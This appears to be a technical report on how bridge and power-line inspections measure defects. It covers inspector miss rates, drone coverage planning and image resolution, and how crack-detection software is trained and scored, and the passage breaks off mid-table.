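Suppose a bridge has 100 cracks. An inspector with roughly the average performance at Purdue reports 65 of them and makes 130 false calls, marking 195 places in total. Program A copies the inspector's report exactly. Program B marks 100 places, of which 80 are real cracks. The inspector reported 57 of those 80 and missed the other 23. None of program B's 20 false calls match the inspector's.

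| | Scored against the inspector's report | Scored against the real cracks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program A, recall | 100% | 65% |
| Program A, precision | 100% | 33% |
| Program B, recall | 29% | 80% |
| Program B, precision | 57% | 80% |

A buyer who sees only the first column will choose program A, even though program B finds more cracks and makes far fewer false calls. ComEd's 86% accuracy figure for its pole model is the same kind of score as those in the first column.

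Combining the reports of several inspectors can improve the answer key. If each inspector misses different cracks by chance, the combined reports will include more of the real ones, much as the combined delamination maps were better than most of the individual maps. But the combined reports of all 30 Purdue inspectors would still omit three of the 70 cracks. A program trained on those reports would learn to treat those three places as sound, and a test based on the same reports could not reveal the error.

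Old inspection reports are also limited because some inspectors write very little down. In the FHWA study, none of the 16 inspectors who took the fewest notes during routine inspections reported a weld mark in the close inspection. If an old report mentions no crack, a developer can't tell whether the inspector examined the weld carefully, glanced at it from two meters away or never looked.

Researchers can measure what inspectors miss only if they establish independently where the defects are. The FHWA researchers drilled cores and tested suspicious welds, and the Purdue researchers made the cracks themselves. Both approaches cost much more than collecting old reports, but without such evidence a developer can show only that a program agrees with inspectors.

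### What inspectors can do that a photograph cannot

These detection rates do not fully reflect the advantages of human inspectors. The teams mapped the delaminated deck poorly, but photographs would have shown little of the damage they found with chains and hammers, because the surface looked almost undamaged. Inspectors can also scrape off rust, shine a light along a weld from the side or push on a bolt. In the FHWA trial, 41% of the inspectors who found a loose bolt had used a hammer, compared with 30% of all inspectors.

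Inspectors can also flag suspected defects for further testing. In the FHWA trial, one inspector made 11 of the 43 false calls on welds, mainly for this reason. The trial counted these as errors, but on a real bridge a technician could have tested the welds. A program working from stored images can also flag something for a second look, but someone then has to go back to the bridge.

Many inspectors did not use these advantages. On the poorly lit retired bridge, fewer than half used a flashlight and only 38% tapped anything with a hammer. The result of comparing a camera with a human inspector therefore depends heavily on whether the inspector gets close, cleans the steel and uses the tools.

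## Planning the images: what coverage measures and what it leaves out

In most drone inspections, the search for defects starts after the flight. In the tunnel trial that *ASIP-Planner* (2026) describes, for example, a drone followed a planned route along the wall, and software later searched the photographs for cracks. If the planned route misses a surface or keeps the drone too far from it, a better inspector or program cannot recover the missing detail.

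Engineers call this kind of planning coverage path planning. *Coverage Path Planning* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 works, describes the aim as covering the whole target while minimizing quantities such as distance, overlap, turns and energy use.

### How software plans a coverage flight

Khalid and Yeum (2026) describe most of the steps in detail in *Ground Sample Distance Constrained k-Coverage Viewpoint Planning via Set Multi-Cover Formulation*. They tested their method on digital models of two statues, an angel and a rooster, but intend it for drone inspection of any structure whose shape is known.

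The software divides a three-dimensional model into small cubes and keeps those with a face open to the outside air. Each of these cubes marks a patch of surface that the drone has to photograph. Khalid and Yeum used cubes between 4 and 10 cm wide.

Next, the software generates candidate viewpoints by placing an imaginary camera a fixed distance straight out from each patch. It discards a viewpoint if another part of the structure blocks the view. If a patch has too few usable views, the software adds tilted ones. When Khalid and Yeum required five views of each of the angel's 473 patches, the software produced 84,820 candidates.

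The software then works out which patches each camera would see. A patch counts as seen if it meets four geometric conditions: its center is close enough, inside the camera's field of view and unobstructed, and the camera faces the surface at an angle of no more than 45°. *GATSBI* (2020), an earlier planner for bridges, similarly counts a point as inspected once it falls within the camera's viewing cone and range.

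The software selects as few candidate viewpoints as it can while covering every patch the required number of times. An exact solver can find the smallest possible set, but for some of the models it had not proved after an hour that its set was the smallest. Khalid and Yeum propose a simpler rule, which repeatedly adds the view that helps most with covering patches that still need photographs and appear in few other views. Its plans used 3% to 16% more viewpoints than the solver's.

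The last step is to join the viewpoints into a short route without collisions, a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of places). Khalid and Yeum left this step out and did not check whether a drone could reach the viewpoints. With the camera settings they chose, the initial viewpoints were only 24 cm from the statues.

### What the objective leaves out

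The selection step has a compact mathematical form:

minimize Σⱼ xⱼ

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ k for every patch i

Here xⱼ is 1 if the plan includes viewpoint j and 0 otherwise, aᵢⱼ is 1 if patch i is visible from viewpoint j, and k is the required number of views. A route planner replaces the first line with the route length or flying time.

This objective has no term for defects. A patch of plain concrete counts as much as a weld where cracks often start, and a photograph that barely meets the distance limit counts as much as a much sharper one.

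An objective based on defects would look different:

maximize Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ

In this version, pᵢ is the expected number of dangerous defects in patch i, and dᵢ is the chance that the planned photographs will reveal one. Maximizing coverage gives the same answer only if defects are equally likely everywhere and the photographs are equally likely to reveal a defect in every patch that counts as seen.

Two inspections with the same coverage can miss very different shares of a bridge's defects. For example, a steel bridge might be divided into 1,000 patches, 50 of which contain the welds where nearly all its fatigue cracks start. A drone that photographs 980 patches has 98% coverage. If the 20 missing patches are random, they will include one weld patch on average, and the photographs will leave out about 2% of the cracks. But if all 20 are weld patches behind bracing that the drone cannot get past,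 the photographs will leave out about 40% of the cracks. *Multi-UAV trajectory planning for 3D visual inspection of complex structures* (2022) cites an earlier bridge test in which one drone reached 99.1% coverage in 105 minutes. An owner would need to know where the other 0.9% was to judge that result.

The coverage figure also depends on how finely the software divides the surface. With 4 cm cubes, Khalid and Yeum's method needed 142 viewpoints to cover the angel once, and it reached 99.96% coverage because one of the 2,781 patches had no usable view. With 10 cm cubes, it reached 100% from 81 viewpoints, 43% fewer. A gap narrower than the cubes can also disappear from the model, and the software then doesn't count the surfaces inside it as missing.

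People who cover similar amounts of a structure can also find different numbers of defects. In *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026), eight graduate students in structural engineering inspected a virtual bridge. Their coverage fell within a fairly narrow range, but they differed in how many defects they documented and how long they took to find them. Eight students are too few to measure how coverage relates to defects found, but the result agrees with the federal trial of bridge inspectors, in which even those who covered most of the welds reported few of the marks.

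### Planners that take defects into account

The simplest improvement is to give some parts of the structure more weight. *UAS-based Automated Structural Inspection Path Planning via Visual Data Analytics and Optimization* (2023) doubles the weight of places where damage tends to appear, such as the undersides of beams at midspan and the deck joints above columns, so the drone scans them at least twice as often as the rest of the bridge. The plan uses an engineer's knowledge, but the only demonstrated gain is more frequent scans, and a second photograph from the same side will probably miss the cracks that the first one missed.

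Another approach is to measure coverage only over structures chosen for inspection. Dharmadhikari and Alexis (2025), in *Semantics-aware Predictive Inspection Path Planning*, developed a planner that does this for ships' ballast tanks. The tanks have a repetitive layout, so the software can predict where the next of these structures will be. In simulations and field trials, the robot finished significantly sooner than with earlier methods and covered at least as much of the chosen structures.

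Cao, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop sweep planning for robotic 3D laser inspection*, put defects into the objective itself. They simulated a robot that scans gears with a laser to determine whether a gear has a worn tooth, a broken tooth or no defect, and how large any defect is. Their planner solves this problem:

minimize expected inspection time

subject to probability of a wrong conclusion ≤ α

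They set α at 5%. After each pass of the laser, a model trained on sound and defective gears generates 64 versions of the complete gear that fit the measurements so far. The planner then picks the pass that will most quickly separate the leading conclusion from the alternatives. A wide pass over many teeth is best when the versions differ in which tooth is damaged, while a close pass over one tooth is better when they differ only in the size of a small crack.

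| Method | Sound gears | Worn gears | Broken gears | Correct conclusions, out of 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed scan of the whole gear | 46.9 s | 46.8 s | 46.9 s | 150 |
| Coverage planning | 4.4 s | 21.0 s | 36.6 s | 148 |
| Planning by defects | 6.4 s | 13.5 s | 15.6 s | 147 |

Planning by defects saved time without improving accuracy. The saving was greatest on broken gears, because the cracks were less than a millimeter wide and the robot had to measure them from close up. After the first pass, it made only 3% of its passes over broken gears from more than 160 mm away, compared with 28% for worn gears. This difference arose without anyone programming it, because the planning objective rewarded closer looks at known cracks, whereas coverage planning rewards only views of new surface.

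This method would be harder to use on a bridge. Cao and colleagues trained their model on about 60 worn and 60 broken copies of the same gear, each with a single defect, while every bridge is different and may have hundreds of defects. They warn that an unfamiliar type of defect could lead to a wrong conclusion with high confidence. Even on familiar defects, the model's confidence rose too early. When the researchers removed a rule requiring at least four passes over the suspected area, 10 of the 50 inspections of worn gears ended with a wrong answer. On a bridge, it is therefore safer to use defect predictions to add close views than to skip surfaces.

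### How much surface fits in one pixel

*UAV-Based Infrastructure Inspections* (2026), a literature review, recommends defining the goal of an inspection before planning the flight, since a search for very fine cracks needs sharper images and may take longer. The usual measure of sharpness is ground sampling distance, the width of real surface shown by one pixel. For a camera facing the surface, the formula is:

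ground sampling distance = pixel width on the sensor × distance ÷ focal length

Consider a camera with pixels 3.5 micrometers (0.0035 mm) wide and a 35 mm lens:

at 10 m: 0.0035 × 10,000 ÷ 35 = 1 mm per pixel

at 3 m: 0.0035 × 3,000 ÷ 35 = 0.3 mm per pixel

A crack 0.3 mm wide is about a third of a pixel wide at 10 m and one pixel wide at 3 m. At 10 m, it darkens only part of each pixel it crosses. A long crack in clean concrete may still show as a faint line, but nobody could measure its width reliably. Even at 3 m, the crack will usually fall across two pixels and only partly darken each one. The cracks on the Carola Bridge, less than 0.2 mm wide, would have been narrower than a pixel at either distance.

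A drone that flies closer to a surface needs many more photographs to cover it. A camera whose images are 6,000 by 4,000 pixels might cover 6 by 4 m in each image from 10 m away, but only 1.8 by 1.2 m from 3 m. Covering the same surface then takes about 11 times as many images, before any overlap. Overlap adds many more, because the same points must appear in several images for software to build a three-dimensional model. With 80% overlap, each point appears in about five successive images.

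A contractor could truthfully report 100% coverage for either flight. An owner who cares about 0.3 mm cracks has to write the ground sampling distance into the definition of coverage, or the contractor can meet the requirement with the cheaper flight.

A longer lens gives the same detail from farther away. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) describes a drone that stays about 5 m from the bridge and records 0.1 to 0.2 mm per pixel. With the pixel size in the example, that would require a lens of roughly 90 to 175 mm. The operators also take wide-angle images to show where on the bridge each close-up belongs.

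### Why the actual photograph may be worse than the plan

The formula gives the best case. If the camera turns to look at a spot off to one side, the spot is farther away and the surface slants away from the camera. Each effect divides by the cosine of the viewing angle, so the ground sampling distance in the direction of the slant becomes:

straight-on value ÷ cos²(angle)

For the same camera and lens, this gives:

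| Distance straight out from the surface | Facing the surface | At 45° | At 60° |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 m | 0.3 mm | 0.6 mm | 1.2 mm |
| 5 m | 0.5 mm | 1.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 10 m | 1.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 4.0 mm |

A photograph taken from 3 m at 60° therefore shows less detail than one taken from 10 m facing the surface. A planner that checks only distance would accept the slanted view. Khalid and Yeum account for the angle by setting the camera distance so that even a view at 45° meets their limit.

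Movement blurs the image. A drone flying at 1 m/s with an exposure of 1/640 second moves about 1.6 mm during each photograph. At 0.3 mm per pixel, this smears the edges of a crack over about five pixels if the crack lies across the direction of flight. To keep the blur to one pixel, the pilot would have to slow to about 0.19 m/s or shorten the exposure to about 1/3,300 second. A shorter exposure lets in less light, which is a problem in the shade under a bridge.

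*Reducing risks and time of inspection of critical infrastructures* (Vivalda, Vivalda and Vivalda, 2026) describes another limit on flight speed, which is the time the camera needs to save each image before it can take the next. At 1 m/s, a camera that takes an image every 0.7 seconds takes them 0.7 m apart. If each image covers 1.2 m in the direction of flight, only 42% of it overlaps the next, well below the 60% to 90% that Vivalda and colleagues cite. They also advise choosing the time of day carefully, because shadows can hide a surface and strong sunlight can overexpose it.

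The geometric test does not account for dirt, so a patch counts as seen even if dirt fills and hides a crack in it. Some faces also point away from any place a drone can fly. From below a bridge, a drone can easily photograph the underside of a beam, but not the ledge on top of the beam's lower flange, where water and dirt collect. In a detailed model, the ledge at least counts as unseen. A model built from photographs taken from below may omit the ledge, so a plan based on it can reach 100% coverage without photographing the ledge.

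An owner can avoid some of these errors by calculating coverage after the flight, using the camera's actual positions, and by rejecting blurred, dark or overexposed images before counting the patches covered.

### Trials on real bridges

*Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion*, a 2025 conference paper by Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen, measured how closely a drone followed its plan. The researchers inspected the Merendreebrug, a concrete road bridge about 130 m long near Ghent, Belgium. The drone spent 13 minutes photographing the bridge from the sides and 19 minutes under the deck. Near the ends of the bridge, where traffic prevented close flights, someone on foot took photographs by hand.

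The bridge blocked the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. The drone's typical (root-mean-square) position error was 0.21 m along the sides and 0.67 m under the deck, where it was sometimes more than 2 m off. Part of the measured error may have come from entering the wrong starting height. These errors did little harm because the drone flew about 5 m from the structure and the team was mainly looking for exposed reinforcing bars. In a search for fine cracks from 3 m, with images only 1.2 m high, an error of 0.67 m could push more than half of the intended area out of the picture. Under the deck, the drone also used the speed and exposure in the blur example, which are adequate for finding exposed bars but not 0.3 mm cracks.

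*A Modular Dual-Camera Pipeline for Micro-Inspection Using Aerial Robots* (Mirtajadini, Rublein and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy for drift. A wide-angle camera on the drone finds the target surface, and software divides it into areas the size of a zoom camera's view. The zoom camera then turns to each area, while the software uses the wide view to correct for the drone's movement. In simulations, this made coverage less sensitive to disturbances. In real trials, the team used the system to find caterpillars and their eggs on trees and to photograph insects in a greenhouse. The software skips an area if the target fills too little of it, so the system may not photograph narrow strips at the edge of a surface.

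At the Merendreebrug, the researchers built a three-dimensional model from the photographs that differed from a laser scan by 3.2 cm on average. The model is accurate enough to direct a repair crew to the right part of a beam, but the average difference is about 100 times the width of a 0.3 mm crack, so this accuracy is not evidence that such cracks are visible. Because the drone had to keep a safe distance from the piers, there was a gap in coverage in the first compartment between the cross-braces.

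Image-recognition software marked 16,822 possible defects in 1,282 photographs taken under the deck. The researchers located each mark on the model and used these positions to discard marks on the road, the ground or objects such as streetlights, and to combine marks within 0.3 m of each other. This left 1,813 candidates. Human reviewers cut the list to 66 in about four hours, or eight seconds per candidate. They then spent 15 minutes classifying these as 24 exposed bars, 16 corrosion spots, nine probable delaminations, eight areas of broken concrete, five cracks and four drainage defects.

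The trial shows that people can quickly sort many false calls, but it does not show how many defects the system missed. The reviewers could reject the software's candidates but could not add defects it had missed. The software found only 42% of the damage on 18 drone images that the researchers had marked by hand. Bartczak and colleagues had not yet compared their list with the latest conventional inspection report.

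Caltrans, California's transportation department, funded a project in which engineers choose the views themselves. Caltrans' *Development of Autonomous Drone Inspection for Bridge Maintenance* (2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first flew a drone by hand to photograph a bridge and built a digital model from the images. A user then selects viewpoints on the model and can preview what the camera should see from each one. At two bridges, a prototype drone flew to the chosen viewpoints and avoided obstacles on its own. An operator handled takeoff and landing and told the drone when to continue to the next viewpoint.

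This workflow lets an engineer include a close view of a worrying weld even if an overall view already covers it. The stated goal included damage assessment, but the researchers judged success by whether the drone's photographs matched the previews. The photographs matched closely, so the drone can take the pictures an engineer asks for. Caltrans reports no test of whether those pictures reveal the bridge's defects.

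### The wire between PG&E's towers

Coverage also depends on what the owner counts. PG&E's regular drone inspections of transmission lines concentrate on the towers and poles. If the company counts these structures, a line qualifies as fully inspected once all of them have been photographed, even though most of the wire hangs between them.

PG&E began its pilot of closer span inspections in 2024. In 2025 it expanded the pilot to 1,550 spans on seven lines, totaling about 180 miles, according to Filsinger Energy Partners. The average span was therefore about 610 feet long.

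One aim of the pilot project was to develop a shot sheet, a list of the photographs a drone crew must take. Written instructions are useful because image quality on manual flights depends on the drone pilot's experience, as PG&E noted in its trial of docked drones. The shot sheet for spans requires images about every 50 feet from both sides of the line, clear enough to show individual strands of wire, with extra images for some pole layouts. That is about 25 photographs for an average span and 38,000 for the whole project.

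In a desktop review of the images, inspectors checked the wires, splices, spacers, vibration dampers and other fittings. They issued 85 tags for conditions that had not been identified in regular inspections, or about one for every 18 spans. Seven were A tags, 63 were E tags and 15 were F tags. Six of the A tags were for damage in the middle of a span, the part farthest from the structures photographed in regular inspections.

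The count of splices gives a better idea of how much the regular photographs left out. Regular drone inspections had identified 774 splices, 38% as many as the pilot's 2,044. A splice is much larger than a broken strand, so photographs that don't show a splice are unlikely to show strand damage in the same place.

A line can count as inspected even when most of its wire has not been photographed closely enough to show individual strands. Suppose the photographs at each tower show strands only in the nearest 50 feet of wire on either side. On a 610-foot span, the photographs from the two towers then cover a total of 100 feet at that level of detail. Coverage is 100% if PG&E counts towers but 16% if it counts wire photographed at strand level.

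Some of the 85 conditions may have developed since the last regular inspection, and others may have been outside its scope. Reviewing the old photographs again would help little if they never showed the wire clearly.

The pilot compares one inspection with another, so it gives no estimate of the defects both missed. A splice can look sound in a strand-level photograph while failing inside. But PG&E labels tags from span images separately, so if the company makes these inspections routine, it can count the dangerous conditions the extra photographs reveal.

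## Training and scoring the software that looks for defects

Developers train image-reading software on photographs in which people have marked the defects with boxes or traced their outlines. The errors penalized during training affect which defects the software learns to find, and the developer's scoring method affects how buyers judge the result. Both the penalties and the scoring can favor large, obvious damage over thin cracks.

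### What training rewards

A detector is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a network that outlines cracks estimates the probability that each pixel in a photograph belongs to a crack. A loss function compares these probabilities with the cracks people marked in the photograph and returns a number, the loss, which is higher when the match is worse. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next photographs.

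Cross-entropy, a standard loss function, assigns a loss of −ln(p) to each crack pixel and −ln(1 − p) to every other pixel, where p is the network's predicted probability of a crack. It then averages these losses over all pixels, very few of which show cracks. *CrackSegFlow* (2026) reports that crack pixels make up 0.25% to 2.84% of the pixels in five public datasets. In S2DS, a set of concrete photographs, they make up 0.36%.

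Suppose a network starts by giving every pixel a 0.5 probability of being part of a crack, for a loss of 0.69. If it learns only that cracks are rare and gives every pixel a probability of 0.0036, the loss falls by 97%, to 0.024, even though the network hasn't located any cracks. Further training usually teaches it to find cracks, but a faint crack a few pixels wide contributes little to the average loss.

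Developers can respond by making misses more expensive. The main part of the loss in *CrackSegFlow* is:

T = TP ÷ (TP + 0.3 × FP + 0.75 × FN)

loss = (1 − T)^1.33

TP is the number of crack pixels the network marks, FP the number of sound pixels it wrongly marks and FN the number of crack pixels it misses. A missed pixel therefore weighs 2.5 times as much as a false one. For a crack of 1,000 pixels, two networks might give these results:

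| | Crack pixels found | Sound pixels wrongly marked | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network A | 600 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Network B | 900 | 500 | 0.12 |

Training with this loss pushes the software toward network B. The cost is more false marks, which add to reviewers' work.

A loss function also can't penalize an error that the network has no chance to make during training. *SAM3-LoRA* (Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general-purpose model that outlines whatever a text prompt names. When every training prompt named a defect that was present in the photograph, the model learned to mark something regardless of the prompt. For example, it outlined a crack when asked to find a car. None of the researchers' ten scores could reveal this problem, because they too used only prompts that named something in the photograph. The researchers reduced the problem by adding training prompts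 for defects that were absent from each photograph, which required no extra labeling.

### Overlap and mean average precision

The usual measure of how well an outline fits is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the software's outline shares with the real defect divided by the total area that the two cover:

IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

Networks A and B both score 60%, although A misses 40% of the crack and B only 10%.

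The same placement error lowers IoU much more for thin defects than for wide ones. If the software marks a crack 3 pixels wide but places it one pixel to the side, its outline and the correct one share 2 pixels of width and together cover 4, so the IoU is 50%. The same error on a spall (a patch where concrete has broken away) 300 pixels wide gives an IoU of 99%.

Average precision (AP) scores a list of detections, each with a confidence. A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a real defect of the right type reaches a set level, such as 50%. The scorer goes down the list from the most confident detection and notes the precision each time another real defect turns up. AP is the sum of these precisions divided by the number of real defects. If there are four cracks and the software makes three detections, of which the first and third are correct:

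AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 42%

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision (AP) averaged over all types of defect. The mAP and AP figures below use a common version that also averages over required IoU levels from 50% to 95%.

Software can get a low AP for cracks even when it finds them. Malaisree and colleagues point out that software often marks one crack as two pieces. Each piece has an IoU of about 50% at best, so the scorer may record one miss and two false detections even though the pieces together cover the crack.

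High scores can also mislead. Suppose a test set has ten spalls of 40,000 pixels each and ten hairline cracks of 1,000 pixels each. Software that marks 95% of the area of every spall, makes no false marks and misses every crack would still find about 93% of the damaged pixels.

| Score | Result |
|---|---:|
| IoU over all defect pixels together | 93% |
| Average of the IoU for spalls and the IoU for cracks | 47.5% |
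| Share of defects found | 50% |
| Share of cracks found | 0% |

Averaging by defect type reveals the missed cracks here because the test covers only two types. If the test also included four other types that the software outlined as accurately as spalls, the average would rise to 79%, even though the software still found no cracks.

The most useful number for an inspector is the share of each dangerous type of defect that the software finds. To calculate it, the developer must decide how much of a crack the software has to mark to count it as found, and whether a branching crack is one defect or several. The developer must also report false calls, because software that marked the whole photograph would find every defect.

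### Scores on bridges and concrete

Before 2026, the largest public set of full bridge photographs with outlined damage was dacl10k, released in 2024 with 9,920 images. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues (2026) published a larger set with sharper photographs. They spent five years collecting 12,896 photographs, mainly of European bridges, with 103,827 outlined defects of six types. Cracks make up 59% of the defects.

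The researchers trained 17 versions of five kinds of detector on the dataset. The table shows the three versions that led on different scores:

| Detector | mAP for outlines, all six types | AP for outlines, cracks | AP for boxes, cracks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EoMT with DINOv3 | 24.2% | 4.7% | 28.4% |
| YOLOv26, largest version | 21.0% | 8.9% | 34.1% |
| RF-DETR, small version | 18.2% | 1.3% | 38.3% |

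EoMT has the best overall average because it is good at algae, rust and spalling, but its crack outlines score about half as well as YOLOv26's. RF-DETR is the best at drawing boxes around cracks but one of the worst at outlining them. If an inspector will look at every marked place, the box score is more relevant. Outlines matter more if the software has to measure the crack.

Farronato and colleagues conclude that the software does not perform well enough for real-world use. It scored poorly at outlining cracks, but the scores do not measure the share of cracks it misses altogether. The test is also easier than an inspection in some ways, because the researchers left out photographs that were badly blurred or contained no defect. A drone inspection produces many photographs of sound concrete, and the software could wrongly report a defect in any of them.

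The labels contain errors too. An outside company drew the outlines, and the researchers checked a sample of about 10% of the images in most batches. They rejected a batch if more than 10% of the defects in the sample were missing or false. An accepted batch could therefore still omit several percent of its defects, and correctly detecting one of these would count as an error.

Foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of images and reuse for many tasks, did much worse without further training. SAM3, the model that outlines whatever a prompt names, had an mAP of 2.0%. The largest version of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that takes both images and text, reached 2.4% for boxes. Even when the researchers gave SAM3 the correct box around each crack, its outlines had an AP of only 1.9%.

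Malaisree and colleagues adapted SAM3 to the S2DS photographs by training small additions equal to less than 1% of the model's weights, using 563 images. The IoU over all pixels rose from 2% to 86%, but the adapted model scored 42% on cracks and 87% on spalling. Most of the defect photographs in the test showed cracks, but spalls cover far more pixels, so they largely determined the overall score.

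The same adapted model had an mAP of 9% and a reported "instance-level recall" of 100%. The recall figure appears to count photographs rather than individual defects. The test contained 27 photographs with cracks and 20 with spalling, and the unadapted model, which marked no spalling, scored 57.4%, or 27 out of 47. A model could score 100% on such a measure by marking one defect in each photograph and missing the rest.

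The adapted model marked about 90% of the crack pixels. The unadapted model marked 99%, but only because it marked large areas of undamaged concrete too.

*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models on structural damage, using multiple-choice questions with four options. On 286 questions about what an image showed, such as the type of material or the amount of damage, the models averaged 48%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 60%. The average was 81% on 401 questions about causes, hazards and repairs. Models released since then may do better, but even a perfect score would not establish that a model can search a bridge for defects, because the questions specify what to look for.

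### Scores on power-line parts

In *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test from InsPLAD, a public set of drone photographs of power lines. They cropped the photographs around individual parts and asked vision-language models whether each part was defective. The models could also answer that they were unable to judge. The test had 766 defective parts and 1,255 sound ones.

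| Model | Defects called sound, before and after training | Sound parts called defective, before and after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0% → 9.8% | 70% → 0.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63% → 7.6% | 0.6% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40% → 5.1% | 2.1% → 0.6% |

Before training on power-line images, the smallest of the three models never labelled a defective part as sound, but it gave no verdict on 20% of the defective parts and flagged most of the sound parts as defective. A buyer who compared only miss rates would therefore choose the least useful model. All three models were much better after training, but a conventional image network called Swin-T did as well as the best of them. Its average accuracy on defective and sound parts was 97.2%, compared with 97.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

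These are good results for a narrower task than inspection. Someone had already located each part and cropped the image around it, so the test does not measure how often software overlooks a part in a full photograph. More than a third of the parts were defective, a far higher share than on a real line.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of defect. The table compares a trained vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, with Swin-T:

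| Correct label | Examples in the test | InternVL3.5-8B | Swin-T |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 6,518 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Rust | 334 | 87% | 92% |
| General corrosion | 184 | 91% | 93% |
| Missing cap | 136 | 70% | 88% |
| Nest | 103 | 98% | 98% |
| Torn | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| Peeling paint | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Average of the seven labels | | 77.9% | 75.9% |

Swin-T correctly named 702 of the 766 defects and InternVL3.5-8B only 657, but InternVL3.5-8B has the higher average over defect types. Four images of peeling paint account for the reversed ranking, because each counts as much in that average as 34 images of missing caps.

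Counting every image equally can hide failures on rare defects. InternVL3.5-8B labeled 98% of images correctly but failed on every torn part. The remedy is to report results for each defect type separately and collect more examples of the rare ones. Four examples are far too few, since a model that recognizes only 47% of cases would still get all four right about one time in 20.

Image size also had a large effect. Developers often shrink photographs before giving them to a network, to save memory and time. Doubling the width and height of the images given to ResNet-50, another conventional network, raised its average over the seven labels from 57% to 81%. At the smaller size, the conventional networks had classified most of the rusty parts as sound.

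Shrinking a photograph before the software analyzes it can lose the detail gained by flying close to a bridge. SAM3 takes images 1,008 pixels wide. If a developer shrinks a 6,000-pixel-wide photograph with a ground sampling distance of 0.3 mm to that width, each pixel represents about 1.8 mm of concrete. Cutting the photograph into tiles avoids this loss but gives the software more images to process. Farronato and colleagues cut their photographs into 148,642 overlapping tiles, more than 11 per photograph.

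### Structures and cameras absent from training

Buyers need to know how the software will perform on their own structures, which were probably not in the developer's dataset, but many tests do not measure this. When neighboring drone photographs overlap by 80%, each crack appears in about five of them. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the photographs to training and tests on the rest, a crack in a test photograph has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of also appearing in at least one training photograph. The software can then score well partly by recognizing cracks from its training.

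The fall in scores on new material can be large. *CrackSegFlow* trained the same kind of network on each of five crack datasets, four of them mainly or entirely of pavement, and tested it on the others. The table gives the IoU for three of the test sets:

| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| CRACK500 | 58% | 31–40% |
| CrackTree260 | 38% | 10–31% |
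| CrackLS315 | 36% | 10–28% |

Part of this drop comes from differences in labeling. The labels in CrackTree260 and CrackLS315 trace each crack with a line one pixel wide. A network trained on thicker labels might draw the same crack five pixels wide, which would give an IoU of 20% even if it followed the crack perfectly.

*Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025), a research review, tested models on crack images from datasets they had not trained on. The most common errors were missing fine cracks and marking other features that looked like cracks.

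Developers can get a more realistic score by keeping related photographs together when they divide a dataset into training and test sets, but they do this to different degrees. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) uses 2,895 photographs of seven bridges and puts all the photographs of each span or section in the same set. Farronato and colleagues divide theirs by inspection batch, so the same bridge may appear in both sets, though not the same part of it. Both methods prevent the software from training on the cracks used to test it. But other parts of the same bridge may share its concrete, stains and lighting, so neither test shows how the software would perform on a new bridge.

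Testing the software on structures it was not trained on is stricter, but it leaves few independent cases. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison with images divided by tower, using 14 towers and three training runs. ResNet-50 recognized 95% of cases on average across six labels and Qwen3-VL-8B 91%, although Qwen3-VL-8B had led on the original division. Qwen3-VL-8B's results also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points compared with 0.5 for ResNet-50, so a single run could have put either model ahead. A developer with photographs of seven bridges could train the software seven times, holding out a different bridge each time, and report the worst result as well as the average.

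*Inspect Any Crack* (2026) describes software trained on more than 20 crack datasets, with three others kept only for testing. Its developers also measured the widths of real cracks with calipers and photographed one 1.5 mm crack from 11 distances. A buyer could use the same method to find the distance at which software starts to miss a crack of a known width.

### Artificial defects

Photographs of dangerous defects are scarce because owners repair the defects when they find them, but developers can generate artificial images. For *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, Wang and Wang (2026) had only 104 real training images of broken edges and discolored glaze on ceramic insulators. They gave pairs of real photographs to an image generator, which produced new images of the same damage. A person rejected unrealistic results, and software then selected the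 images most similar to real ones.

Adding artificial images to the training set raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.615 to 0.739 on 308 real test images. The researchers estimate that this was equivalent to having four to five times as many real images. No insulator appeared in both training and testing. However, every test image showed a damaged insulator, so the software only had to identify the type of damage, and the result does not show that artificial images help it detect damage.

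In *CrackSegFlow*, adding 16 artificial images for each real one raised the IoU for crack detection by about five percentage points on average when the training and test images came from the same dataset. The gains on unfamiliar datasets were larger. For networks trained on CFD, a small pavement dataset, the average IoU on the other four datasets rose from 22% to 43% after the researchers replaced the training images with artificial ones resembling the new cracks. Making these images required the shapes of some cracks from each new dataset, for which the researchers used 10% of its labeled training images. An owner would have to pay for similar labeling on its own bridges.

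Artificial images reproduce known kinds of damage, so they are less likely to help with an unfamiliar kind of failure. Developers also still need real defects for testing.

### The Iowa State University bridge study

The Institute for Transportation's *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (2025) describes software that Iowa State University researchers developed for the state's transportation department. The software finds cracks and spalling in concrete and estimates their size. The report concludes that the software detects defects significantly better than traditional inspection and that comparison with field data confirmed its accuracy.

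The comparison covers the sizes of three defects:

| Defect | Software's estimate | Actual measurement | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
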